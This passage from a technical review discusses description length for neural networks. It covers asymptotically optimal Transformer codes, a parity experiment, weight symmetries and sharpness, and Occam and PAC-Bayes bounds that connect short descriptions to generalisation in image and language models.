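No single Transformer can meet the first condition, because it has a fixed number of layers and can read only a limited amount of input. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider families of ever larger Transformers. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if each member does as well, up to one shared constant, as the best program that runs within a given number of steps and amount of memory. They prove that such a family exists by constructing one.

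1. Choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its program from a tape.
2. Use ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into Transformer weights, to build attention and feed-forward weights that simulate the machine. More steps require more layers.
3. Put extra tokens in front of the input and store the program in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them.
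4. Give the weights that contain a program of z bits a codeword of z bits, and give all other weights no codeword.

A Transformer trained in the ordinary way would have no description under this code. The construction shows only that the guarantee can be achieved.

The second construction is closer to practice. Each weight is uncertain, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, and the prior is a learned mixture of bell curves. The proof requires all layers to share the same weights, so that a longer running time doesn't lengthen the description. It also requires groups of weights to share one mixture. For the weights that store the program, the mixture puts half its probability at −1 and half at 1, so each program bit takes one bit to encode. Unused places on the tape keep the prior's distribution and take no bits. Gradient descent can minimise this objective, but not the one that uses the fraction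 code.

Shaw and colleagues also compare standard methods with the ideal of z bits. Combining quantisation, shared layers and a variable number of program tokens gives a code length of z plus the logarithm of the memory limit. Without quantisation, each program bit takes several bits. If the number of tokens is fixed, the code length grows with the memory limit even when the program is tiny, and without shared layers it also grows with the time limit.

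Most of an ordinary Transformer's weights are in its feed-forward matrices, but storing the program there instead of in extra tokens works much less well. In their construction, a program of z bits fills on the order of z² weights, and the matrices' rank grows in proportion to z. A program of 1,000 bits would fill roughly a million weights, and low-rank factorisation would not compress them much. They leave open whether a better arrangement exists.

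The guarantee also doesn't extend to already-trained networks. It concerns the best weights that the objective allows, and most other weights may have needlessly long codewords. Shaw and colleagues say that a universal code need not be useful for comparing networks trained with some other objective. But most people who measure the description length of weights want to make such comparisons.

### The parity experiment

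Shaw and colleagues tested whether the second objective favours good solutions by training Transformers to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. The 100,000 training strings had up to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. The network had 42 layers because the known solution processes one symbol per layer. They compared ordinary training, training with the second objective, and a network that started from weights built by hand with ALTA.

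| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly, but only the hand-built one worked on longer strings. Its total description is over 3,000 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights. Without any model, describing the labels would take one bit each, or 100,000 bits in total. The hand-built network shortens that description by a factor of more than 100, while the network trained from random weights makes it 28 times longer.

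So the right solution clearly scores better on the objective, but training fails to find it. Shaw and colleagues investigated why using a much smaller network that copies four binary inputs to four outputs. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total. The best result from random starting weights took 337 bits, and to get it they had to count only a hundredth of the weights' description length during training. When they counted all of it, the weights took 3 bits, the accuracy was 54%, and the total was 2,640 bits. This network is useless, like Hinton and van Camp's, but here it has the longest total description of the three, so the objective isn't at fault. The mixture had collapsed into a single broad bell curve, whereas the hand-built solution has a narrow peak at each of the few values its weights take.

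The table's figure of 870 bits is the divergence between the weights' distribution and a mixture fitted to those same weights. It leaves out the bits needed to state the mixture, which the proof treats as a constant. A mixture of three bell curves has eight free parameters, which take 128 bits at 16 bits each. If ten groups of weights each had their own mixture, stating them would add 1,280 bits. That would more than double the total but leave it far below 2.8 million.

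The experiment also doesn't test the asymptotic guarantee. The hand-built network stores its algorithm in the attention and feed-forward weights and ignores the extra tokens, rather than simulating a Turing machine. And with only one correct solution on one task, we can't tell whether some network that fails on longer strings has a shorter description. Abudy and colleagues tested this more directly by starting searches from perfect networks.

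### Compressors give only upper bounds

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and the proof is short. If some procedure could compute it for every object, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would need only a few thousand bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

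We can still approach the complexity from above. The length of any program that prints the object is an upper bound, and running more programs for longer may lower it. But we can't tell when we have found the shortest program, because a shorter one that is still running might still print the object. Limiting the running time makes the search finite, but trying every program of even 100 bits is infeasible.

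A compressor gives only an upper bound on the length of a network's shortest description. This makes it hard to say that one network is simpler than another, because proving it would require an upper bound for the first network and a lower bound for the second.

The parity experiment shows how loose such a bound can be. The network that failed on longer strings took 2.8 million bits, but it has a much shorter description. A short program could generate the random training strings from a seed, label them by counting ones, and repeat the training. The training code might take tens of thousands of bits, perhaps a hundredth of the measured length. The hand-built network would probably still be simpler, but by less than the measured factor of 3,000.

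Requential coding also relies on the fact that a recipe for training a network describes the network, however irregular its weights look. People who want a measure of how the network works may therefore prefer a weaker compressor that ignores how the network was trained. That choice is reasonable, but Kolmogorov complexity does not justify it.

### Is simplicity relative to a language?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the underlying objection in 1955. He called an object "grue" if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We expect the next one to be green, but "all emeralds are green" seems the simpler hypothesis only because our language has a word for green. Speakers who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the opposite combination, would need a longer definition for green than for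 grue.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to programs. Printing zeros forever takes a shorter program than printing ten zeros and then ones in an ordinary language, but a longer one in a suitably "gruesome" universal language. Similarly, a code for weights that had a symbol for square roots would make √2, which the fraction code cannot express, almost as simple as 1/2.

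One reply is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, because predictors built on different universal languages almost surely converge to the same predictions. According to Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the language matters only for short sequences, and we can reduce even that effect by putting our prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data.

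Another reply is that, although the ideal predictors are uncomputable, computable approximations exist, and we can treat the ideal as a standard to work towards.

Neth uses a construction by Hilary Putnam to argue that we cannot rely on both replies at once. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Another computable predictor may learn it easily, so the predictions of two approximations of the ideal can differ forever. The convergence theorem covers only the uncomputable predictors being approximated. Every compressor that anyone has run on a network is computable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

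Sterkenburg goes further and argues that every computable predictor corresponds to some description length, and so favours what is simple by some standard. Advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no content until someone specifies the standard. Sterkenburg thinks arguments that one universal language is more natural than the rest "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about which patterns the world is likely to contain. On this view, it would be more useful to ask which assumptions a learning method makes and which data they suit.

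## Should equivalent parameters have the same description length?

If we swap two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. But the list of its weights changes, and under many codes, the number of bits needed to write it down changes too. We can treat description length as a property of the weights as written or as a property of the function. Anyone designing a code for a single network's parameters has to choose between these, but the choice doesn't arise for parametric complexity, which depends only on which distributions a class contains.

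### Many ways to write one function

The units in a hidden layer of 512 can be listed in 512! orders without changing the function. A code with a separate codeword for each order uses log₂ 512!, or about 3,900, bits to record which one was chosen. *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks* (Basu and Varshney, 2018) removes this waste for networks whose weights take only a few values. Its code records how many units have each possible value as their first weight, then divides each of these groups by the second weight, and so on, without listing the units in order. For random weights, the code's average length is within 2 bits of the theoretical minimum. If each of the 512 units has 512 incoming weights of 4 bits, the layer takes about a million bits, of which the order accounts for only 0.4%, and this share is smaller in wider layers.

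Networks with ReLU units also have a continuous symmetry. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling its incoming weights and bias therefore doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the factor can be different for each unit. In the code that writes weights as fractions, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 take 14 bits together, while the equivalent pair, 100 and 1/100, takes 38.

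In an attention layer, the scores depend only on the product of two matrices, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the scores. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in weights to such symmetries. Nobody has a complete list of them, and *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) calls their existence and number open questions.

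There are two ways to turn a code for weights into a description length for functions. One is to use the length of the shortest codeword among all the settings that compute the function. The other is to add up the probabilities the code assigns to those settings and take −log₂ of the sum. Both methods give equivalent networks the same length, but the two lengths can differ. If all 512! orders of a layer's hidden units have equally long codewords, taking the shortest saves nothing, while summing the probabilities saves log₂(512!), or about 3,900 bits.

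*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses the bits-back argument to achieve the second kind of saving on real language models. The models were pruned with SliceGPT, which makes it possible to rotate the activations at certain points and undo the rotation in the next matrices. Ordinary transformers don't have this symmetry.

1. The sender rotates the weights into a standard position, which anyone can compute from the weights.
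2. The sender removes some bits from the part of the file that is already compressed, and uses them to pick a random rotation.
3. The sender applies this rotation to the weights and stores the result.
4. The receiver computes the standard position from the stored weights, works out which rotation the sender used, and puts the missing bits back.

The receiver can recover the random bits from the weights and a few extra bits that determine some signs, without the data that Hinton and van Camp's scheme requires. The files shrank by 3–5%, and *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) reports savings of up to 5–7%. A rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 free numbers, so this saving grows in proportion to the size of the matrices, unlike the saving from the order of the units.

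### Making a flat minimum sharp

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged the idea that flat minima correspond to short descriptions because their weights need little precision. They proved that if the loss has any curvature at a minimum of a ReLU network, rescaling the weights can produce an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp.

For example, suppose a network with two weights predicts w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1. When w₁ is positive, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 gives zero error and computes the same function. At each such pair, the largest curvature of the loss is 2(w₁² + w₂²).

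| Weights | Steepest curvature | Worst error if each weight moves by up to 0.1 | Worst error if each weight moves by up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 3 and 1/3 | 18.2 | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| 100 and 1/100 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.044 |

In the last row, a change of 0.1 is ten times the size of the second weight. A quantiser with the same spacing for both weights would need steps small enough for the small weight and a range wide enough for the large one. To keep the error from either weight's rounding below 0.01, it needs about 3.3 bits per weight in the first row and 16.6 in the last.

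Measuring the volume of the good region doesn't solve the problem. The pairs with w₁w₂ ≈ 1 form a strip that keeps getting thinner but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither weight matrix is zero, so by this measure all minima are equally flat. We could count only the part of the region that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without leaving the region. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, calculate that in a two-weight model this part has the same area at every rescaled pair, and suggest that volume may be more robust than other measures of flatness.

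However, their example works because each layer has only one weight. Multiplying a layer of n₁ weights by α and dividing the next layer, of n₂ weights, by α multiplies volumes by α^(n₁−n₂). A network for MNIST with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. Doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second would shorten a description based on volume by 77,400 bits, while the prequential code for all the MNIST labels took only 4,100 bits. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling the random changes to the size of the weights.

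Dinh and colleagues don't dispute that the flat minima found by ordinary training have tended to do better on new data. They argue that flatness can't explain this unless we also say how we wrote the weights. The objection is less of a problem for description length than for flatness, because a sender who wants a short message can send 1 and 1 instead of the equivalent 100 and 1/100. But then someone has to search the equivalent settings for the one with the shortest description.

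### Letting the scale adapt

A simple remedy, based on the last column of the table, is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the worst rise in loss within a region that scales with the weights, and prove that rescaling doesn't change it. Multiplying one of an attention layer's two matrices by an arbitrary invertible matrix and the other by its inverse can still change it, because this mixes weights of different sizes. Adaptive sharpness is also a rise in loss rather than a code length, so it doesn't measure how many bits are needed to describe a network.

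*Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) applies the remedy to the number of bits, which is the divergence in the bits-back formula. It lets the sender choose the prior's width after training, separately for each weight matrix or, in a refined version, for each row and column. If a row of weights doubles, the widths of its noise and prior can double too, which leaves the divergence unchanged. The sender also has to send the widths, but a 512 × 512 weight matrix has at most 1,024 of them. The method therefore gives equivalent parameters the same number of bits, at least when they differ only by rescaling.

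Tsuzuku and colleagues get a longer description length than necessary because they make the prior as wide as the noise. They state that this minimises the divergence, which is generally false. For a weight with mean 1 and noise of width 0.1, their choice gives 72 bits, while a prior about as wide as the weight itself gives 3.3. Rescaling changes neither length, so invariance doesn't guarantee an efficient code.

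### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling moves the network to a different point in weight space, whereas a change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers. For example, the loss (w − 2)² has a curvature of 2. If we describe the same weight by s = w/10, the loss becomes (10s − 2)², which has a curvature of 200. Dinh and colleagues showed that changes of coordinates can also make sharp minima flat and flat ones sharp.

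*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) argues that the curvature changes under reparametrization only when we forget to convert the metric, the rule that assigns lengths to steps in weight space. A step of 1 in s is a step of 10 in w, so the metric for s is 100, and dividing the curvature by it gives 200/100 = 2 again. Any metric works, as long as we convert it. The same holds for a prior's density, as in the Wallace–Freeman formula, where relabelling the coin's bias left the number of bits unchanged.

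They also approximated the mixture code's probability for one trained network in two forms, the original and one that separates the length of the weight vector from its direction. The two values agree if we apply the conversion. If we forget it, the natural logarithm of the probability is −212.7 in the first form and −227.1 in the second, which would make the second description about 21 bits longer.

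This determines the number of bits once somebody has chosen a prior, but it doesn't answer the argument from rescaling. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. With the ordinary metric, the pair 100 and 1/100 still has a curvature of 20,000. Under a bell-curve prior of width 1 for each weight, the bits-back length of this pair is over 7,000 bits more than that of the pair 1 and 1.

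A metric that varies from point to point might deal with both problems. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information, and states that the resulting sharpness is the same for all smooth rewritings that preserve the function, while ordinary sharpness can be made arbitrarily large or small by such rewritings. "Arbitrarily small" is too strong, since the two-weight network's steepest curvature never falls below 4. Kristiadi and colleagues had already noted a more serious difficulty. The Fisher information is zero in a network's free directions, such as along the two-weight network's valley, so it isn't a proper metric and we can't divide by it.

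The learning coefficient λ is unchanged by rescaling and by smooth changes of coordinates. It is 1/2 at every point of the two-weight network's valley, so making the tolerance four times smaller always adds one bit. But λ determines only how fast the description length grows as the tolerance shrinks. If we double the range of a uniform prior for each of a million weights, the description becomes a million bits longer at every tolerance, while λ stays the same.

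Estimates of λ are less robust than λ itself, because the estimator's pull towards the starting weights depends on ordinary distance. If we treat the two-weight network's loss as quadratic near the minimum, nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300 would give an estimate of 0.14 when the weights are 1 and 1, and 0.50 when they are 100 and 1/100.

### How much error to allow

Two settings of the weights rarely compute exactly the same function once we round them. Even He and colleagues' rotated weights produced slightly different outputs, which they corrected with a few extra bits. So in practice we ask for the shortest description of any network that is close enough to the original:

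R(ε) = the smallest L(θ′) among all settings θ′ whose loss is at most ε above that of θ.

Plotting R against the tolerance ε gives a rate–distortion curve, the standard tool in information theory for compression that allows errors. The curve never rises as ε grows. A single description length for a network is one point on this curve.

Two such curves can cross. Suppose network A has 10 important weights and 90 minor ones, and dropping a minor weight raises the loss by 0.001. Network B has 40 weights, and dropping any one of them raises the loss by 0.01. Each weight takes 8 bits, and the rises in loss add up. The sender transmits each network's weights in order of importance, starting with the most important, and can stop early.

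| Tolerance | Bits for A | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 720 | 312 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 280 |
| 0.07 | 240 | 264 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 240 |

A is more than twice as complex as B at a tolerance of 0.01 but a third as complex at 0.1, even though the networks themselves are the same in both rows. Someone compressing a network for use may never get near the tiny tolerances that the learning coefficient describes.

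Urdshals and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.5 because the loss curves of their quantised models bent there, and they report similar results at other values. This is still a large tolerance. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, raising the loss by 0.31 was equivalent to undoing 92% of the training.

Whether two parameter settings are equivalent depends as much on what is measured as on the tolerance. Doubling the last layer's weights in a classifier leaves its first choice for every input unchanged but makes its probabilities more extreme. The two versions are therefore equivalent when measured by accuracy, but not by cross-entropy loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is sensitive to this scaling. For a linear classifier that makes no training errors, it falls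 towards zero as the weights grow.

### Which inputs count

Two networks can also be equivalent on some inputs and not on others. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. One network computes max(0, x), and another computes max(0, x) − 5 · max(0, x − 3). Both output 1, 2 and 3 on the training inputs, but on an input of 4 the first outputs 4 and the second outputs −1.

In the fraction code, the weights and bias of the second network's extra unit take 27 bits, on top of the 14 for the unit that both networks share. If we measure the loss only on the training inputs, we can delete the extra unit without increasing the loss, and both networks take 14 bits. If we also measure the loss on the input 4, the second network needs all 41 bits. A compressor that checks only the training data can therefore remove whatever a network does in rare situations, and the short description it returns then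 describes a different function.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) treats two parameter settings as equivalent if they give the same predictions on a chosen set of inputs. This divides the weight space into sets of equivalent settings. Adding inputs can split these sets but never merge them, so if the description length is based on the total probability of a set, an exact description can't become shorter. This need not hold if the description only has to keep the average loss within a tolerance, because adding easy inputs can lower the average.

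Fan and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by keeping the trained weights fixed, varying the number of images used to calculate the loss, and estimating the volume of the region where the loss stayed below 0.1. The volume almost always shrank as they added images. The exceptions involved datasets in which some classes were much more common than others. When they calculated the loss on 1% of the MNIST images, a network trained on all 60,000 had a smaller region than one trained on that 1%, so by volume it would take more bits to describe. When they used the full set, the loss of the network trained on 1% was above 0.1 even with its weights unchanged, so even an exact description of those weights would not meet that tolerance.

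### The file and the hypothesis

Anyone who pays to store a file cares about its actual length, and can't subtract bits for symmetries that the compressor doesn't use. The file can also contain information that the function lacks. For example, somebody could hide a message of about 480 bytes in a network by choosing the order of its 512 hidden units, without changing any of its outputs.

The choice between equivalent weights also affects further training. In the two-weight network, gradient descent is stable near the pair 1 and 1 for step sizes up to 0.5, but near 100 and 1/100 it is stable only up to 0.0001. A measure that gives both pairs the same value can't be used to predict this difference.

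If the network is a hypothesis about the data, equivalent parameters should have the same description length. Equivalent networks make the same predictions, so a difference between their description lengths cannot explain a difference in performance. Rissanen's theory supports this view. But even if a network's description length is the same for all equivalent parameters, it still depends on the prior, the tolerance and the inputs.

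An experiment could separate the two positions by rewriting trained networks at random, without changing their functions, and measuring their description lengths again. If rewriting a network changes its length about as much as lengths differ between networks, the original ranking largely reflected how the networks were written. The experiment could then test whether a length that depends on the parameters or one that depends only on the function better predicts the quantity of interest. Kwon and colleagues made a similar comparison using sharpness to predict errors on new data. Making sharpness independent of scale raised its rank correlation with the gap between training and test performance from 0.17 to 0.64, which favours giving equivalent parameters the same length. But Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a scale-independent measure and found correlations near zero or negative for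 larger image models, so removing the dependence on how a network is written isn't enough by itself.

For other purposes, measuring description length on the weights could be more useful than measuring it on the function they compute. If the length of the weights predicted how well a network performs after rounding, or how quickly it learns a new task, and the length of the function did not, that would be a reason to let equivalent parameters have different lengths.

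## Does a short description of the parameters predict performance on new data?

People who measure a network's description length usually hope to learn about its generalisation gap, the amount by which its error on new data exceeds its error on the training data. A short description might guarantee a small gap, only correlate with one, or cause one. A guarantee requires a proof, a correlation requires measurements on many networks, and a causal claim requires an experiment that deliberately changes the description length.

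Held-out data is enough to measure how well a network performs. With 10,000 held-out examples, one can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, regardless of the weights. Description length is interesting because it could explain why the error on new data is close to the training error.

### The Occam bound

Suppose that a classifier has a true error rate e and gets a share ê of m training examples wrong. If somebody picked the classifier before drawing the examples, and drew them independently, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample is misleading:

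P(e − ê > ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²).

But the network is chosen after training has used the examples, and with enough networks to choose from, some will fit them by luck. The solution is to make the inequality hold for all networks at once, with a different ε for each.

1. Before seeing the data, fix a prefix code that gives each model h a codeword of L(h) bits.
2. Accept a total failure probability of δ, and allot δ · 2^(−L(h)) of it to model h. By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most δ.
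3. For each model, choose the ε at which Hoeffding's limit equals the model's share, so that exp(−2mε²) = δ · 2^(−L).
4. The chance that at least one model exceeds its own ε is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), and therefore at most δ.

Solving step 3 for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

e − ê ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / (2m)).

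The bound holds for the trained network, regardless of the training method. If the network makes no training errors, a tighter bound applies, because a model with true error e gets all m examples right with probability only (1 − e)^m. The table shows both bounds for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description, bits | Largest gap, in points | Largest true error if there are no training errors |
|---|---|---|
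| 100 | 2.7 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.3 | 13.0% |
| 100,000 | 83.3 | 75.0% |

Halving the gap that the general bound allows requires a description about a quarter as long. For descriptions longer than roughly 144,000 bits, the bound allows a gap of 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

Most descriptions of real networks are far too long to give a useful limit on the gap between training error and true error. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Blier and Ollivier considered, the 428 million bits of raw weights give a limit of over 5,000 percentage points, and the pruned and rounded version still gives almost 1,000. The network trained in a random subspace took 92,800 bits, which gives a limit of 80 points. The weights of their small MNIST network took only about 9,300 bits, which limits the gap to 23 points. If that network's training error was close to its test error of 10%,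 its true error is below about 33%, compared with 90% for guessing.

### Replacing the length with a divergence

The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this to networks with uncertain weights. Fix a prior π over the weights before seeing the data, and let training produce a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

average e − average ê ≤ √((KL(Q, π) ln 2 + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)),

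where the averages are over networks drawn from Q and the divergence is in bits. If Q puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is that model's code length, and the formula is almost the Occam bound again.

The divergence is the net length from the bits-back argument. That length was useless as a file size, but the guarantee doesn't require sending a file, so the recovered random bits can be deducted in full. However, the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q, rather than the error of one particular network.

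Even with this deduction, it takes about 200,000 bits to specify 13 million weights only slightly more precisely than the prior does, and that is already too many for 50,000 examples.

### From image classifiers to language models

Learning theorists call a bound vacuous if guessing would also satisfy it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, credit several earlier papers with producing non-vacuous bounds for neural networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed such bounds for networks with random weights. In 2018, Arora, Ge and colleagues derived bounds by compressing trained networks, and Zhou, Veitch and colleagues extended the approach to ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds in 2022.

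Language models posed a new problem because the words in a text are not independent. Treating whole documents as the independent examples avoids this, but a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous document-level bound in 2024 by compressing models more than a hundredfold, but according to Finzi and colleagues, this much compression severely degrades the models' performance.

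A second paper by Lotfi and colleagues that year counted tokens instead. It keeps each context from the training text and asks how the loss would change if the next token were drawn again from the true distribution. There are vastly more tokens than documents, so the description can be much longer. Finzi and colleagues kept this set-up and improved the inequality. Their bound limits the gap, in nats per token, to

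C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights.

- C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for δ. V is the number of different tokens, so ln V is the loss from guessing.
- Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. When it varies little, the average is easier to pin down.
- √(2C) is the price of smoothing. A model's loss has no upper limit, since it can give a token almost no probability, so the proof mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing. At 4 bits per parameter, guessing gets a weight of about 12%.

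The table gives the result for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, leaving out the loss from rounding. Σ is 0.4, roughly its measured value for a model with a billion parameters.

| Term | 4 bits per parameter | 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Σ√C | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Total, in nats | 2.18 | 0.71 |

With the 2024 inequality, the total at 4 bits would be about 3.5. Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound at 4 bits on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They left out the largest Pythia model because it did not work after rounding. A typical training loss is about 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. Adding 2.18 nats raises that to about 65 tokens, compared with 50,257 for random guessing.

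The bound is far from vacuous, but it greatly overestimates the gap between training loss and loss on new data, which is tiny when a model sees each token only once. It also does little to explain why larger models do better. If the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter stay fixed, C is the same for a model of any size. The bound improves with scale only because the training loss, the loss variation and the damage from rounding all fall.

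To argue that C itself falls, Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a model from the area between the training curve and its final loss. By this estimate, the information grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count, and would drop below 4 bits per parameter somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. But the estimate is not the length of any code, as explained under the fourth view, so a bound that uses it is not guaranteed to hold.

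### The requential bound

Qiu and colleagues fixed this problem in 2026 by using the requential code, which is a valid code for a student network, in the same inequality. At around 1 bit per parameter, the guaranteed gap is about a third of what 4-bit rounding gives. For language models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their bound was lower than even an idealised version of the earlier one that assumes rounding to 4 bits does no damage.

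For web text split into characters, guessing uniformly among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats. With 2 billion training tokens, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The 4-bit bound got worse over the same range, because the description grows with the parameter count while the amount of data stays the same. When the largest model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats.

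The number of bits per parameter also shrinks as the models grow. If that trend continues, C and the guaranteed gap both go to zero. This is the strongest result so far connecting a short description to good performance at scale. It uses a real code, unlike the earlier extrapolation.

The guarantee applies to the student, not to a network trained in the ordinary way. Like every token-level bound, it covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data, so a network that recognised those contexts and produced nonsense everywhere else could satisfy it just as well. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation to whole new texts still needs an explanation.

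Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms rose faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. They interpret this as predicting that the model gradually overfits. But the requential code can only grow and the number of distinct tokens stayed the same, so the direction of the effect was certain in advance and only its size could have been informative.

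### Does the guarantee come from simplicity?

The Occam bound holds for any prefix code fixed before the data is seen, even if the code doesn't give short codewords to simple models. One could give the shortest codewords to the networks with the most irregular weights, and the same bound would hold for them.

This problem has been known for as long as the bound. In 1987 Blumer and colleagues published a similar result under the title "Occam's Razor", and wrote that the razor produces hypotheses that will probably predict future observations. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that Judea Pearl had already analysed such results in 1978 and found that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Pearl would have got the same results from any other set with equally many hypotheses. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann made the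 same point with what he called an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also concludes that the paper by Blumer and colleagues is not really about Occam's razor.

A short codeword is evidence that a model will perform well on new data because few models can have one. A prefix code can give codewords of up to 1,000 bits to at most 2^1000 models. The chance that any of them fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes perfectly is below 2^(−165,000). If one of them fits the real labels perfectly, luck is not a plausible explanation, whether or not the model is simple. The code must have given short codewords to models that suit the data.

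A short codeword alone does not show that a network performs well. Somebody could choose an untrained network before seeing the training data and give it a one-bit codeword. The bound would then limit the gap between its training and test error to 0.6 percentage points. That limit would be correct, because the network gets about 90% of the labels wrong in both training and testing.

Sterkenburg replies that simplicity matters as a property of a whole class of hypotheses. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. It doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are written down, and it need not match the number of parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably placed points, every possible labelling is produced by some α. Training errors are guaranteed to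 reflect true errors across a class, for every distribution of the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls. Wanting this guarantee is a reason to choose a simple class, but how simple depends on prior knowledge, since a very simple class may contain nothing that predicts well.

This defence resembles the first view, which also treats complexity as a property of the class. It doesn't help compare two trained networks with the same architecture, because they come from the same class.

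A sequel with the same main title goes further. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends the practice of accepting a somewhat worse fit for the sake of simplicity. The learner arranges many classes in a sequence, gives each a weight w, and adds to the training error a penalty proportional to

√((VC dimension − log w − log δ) / m).

If every class contains a single hypothesis, only the weights matter, and this becomes the Occam bound with −log w as the description length.

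The philosopher John Norton objects to arguments of this kind that simplicity only stands in for facts about the subject at hand. The penalty helps if good hypotheses come early in the sequence and hurts if they don't, so using it seems to assume what should be justified. Sterkenburg answers with luckiness, the idea behind Grünwald's luckiness functions, which is that a preference can improve the guarantee a lot if it suits the problem and weaken it only a little if it doesn't. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with using the largest class without a penalty, the guarantee is about 44% tighter if the best hypothesis first appears in class 25, and only about 2% looser if it first appears in class 100. One can therefore prefer simpler hypotheses without believing that the truth is simple.

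The argument is even stronger for description lengths. Suppose we have 2^10,000 networks and give each a codeword of 10,000 bits, which allows a gap of 26.3 points. We could instead use the first bit to mark whether a network belongs to a favoured set of 2^1000. Networks in the set then take 1,001 bits, which reduces their allowed gap to 8.3 points, while all others take 10,001 bits, which increases theirs by about a thousandth of a point.

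But this argument works for any favoured set, including one drawn at random, so it justifies having some preference but not a preference for simple networks in particular. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory does not determine which sequence of classes to choose.

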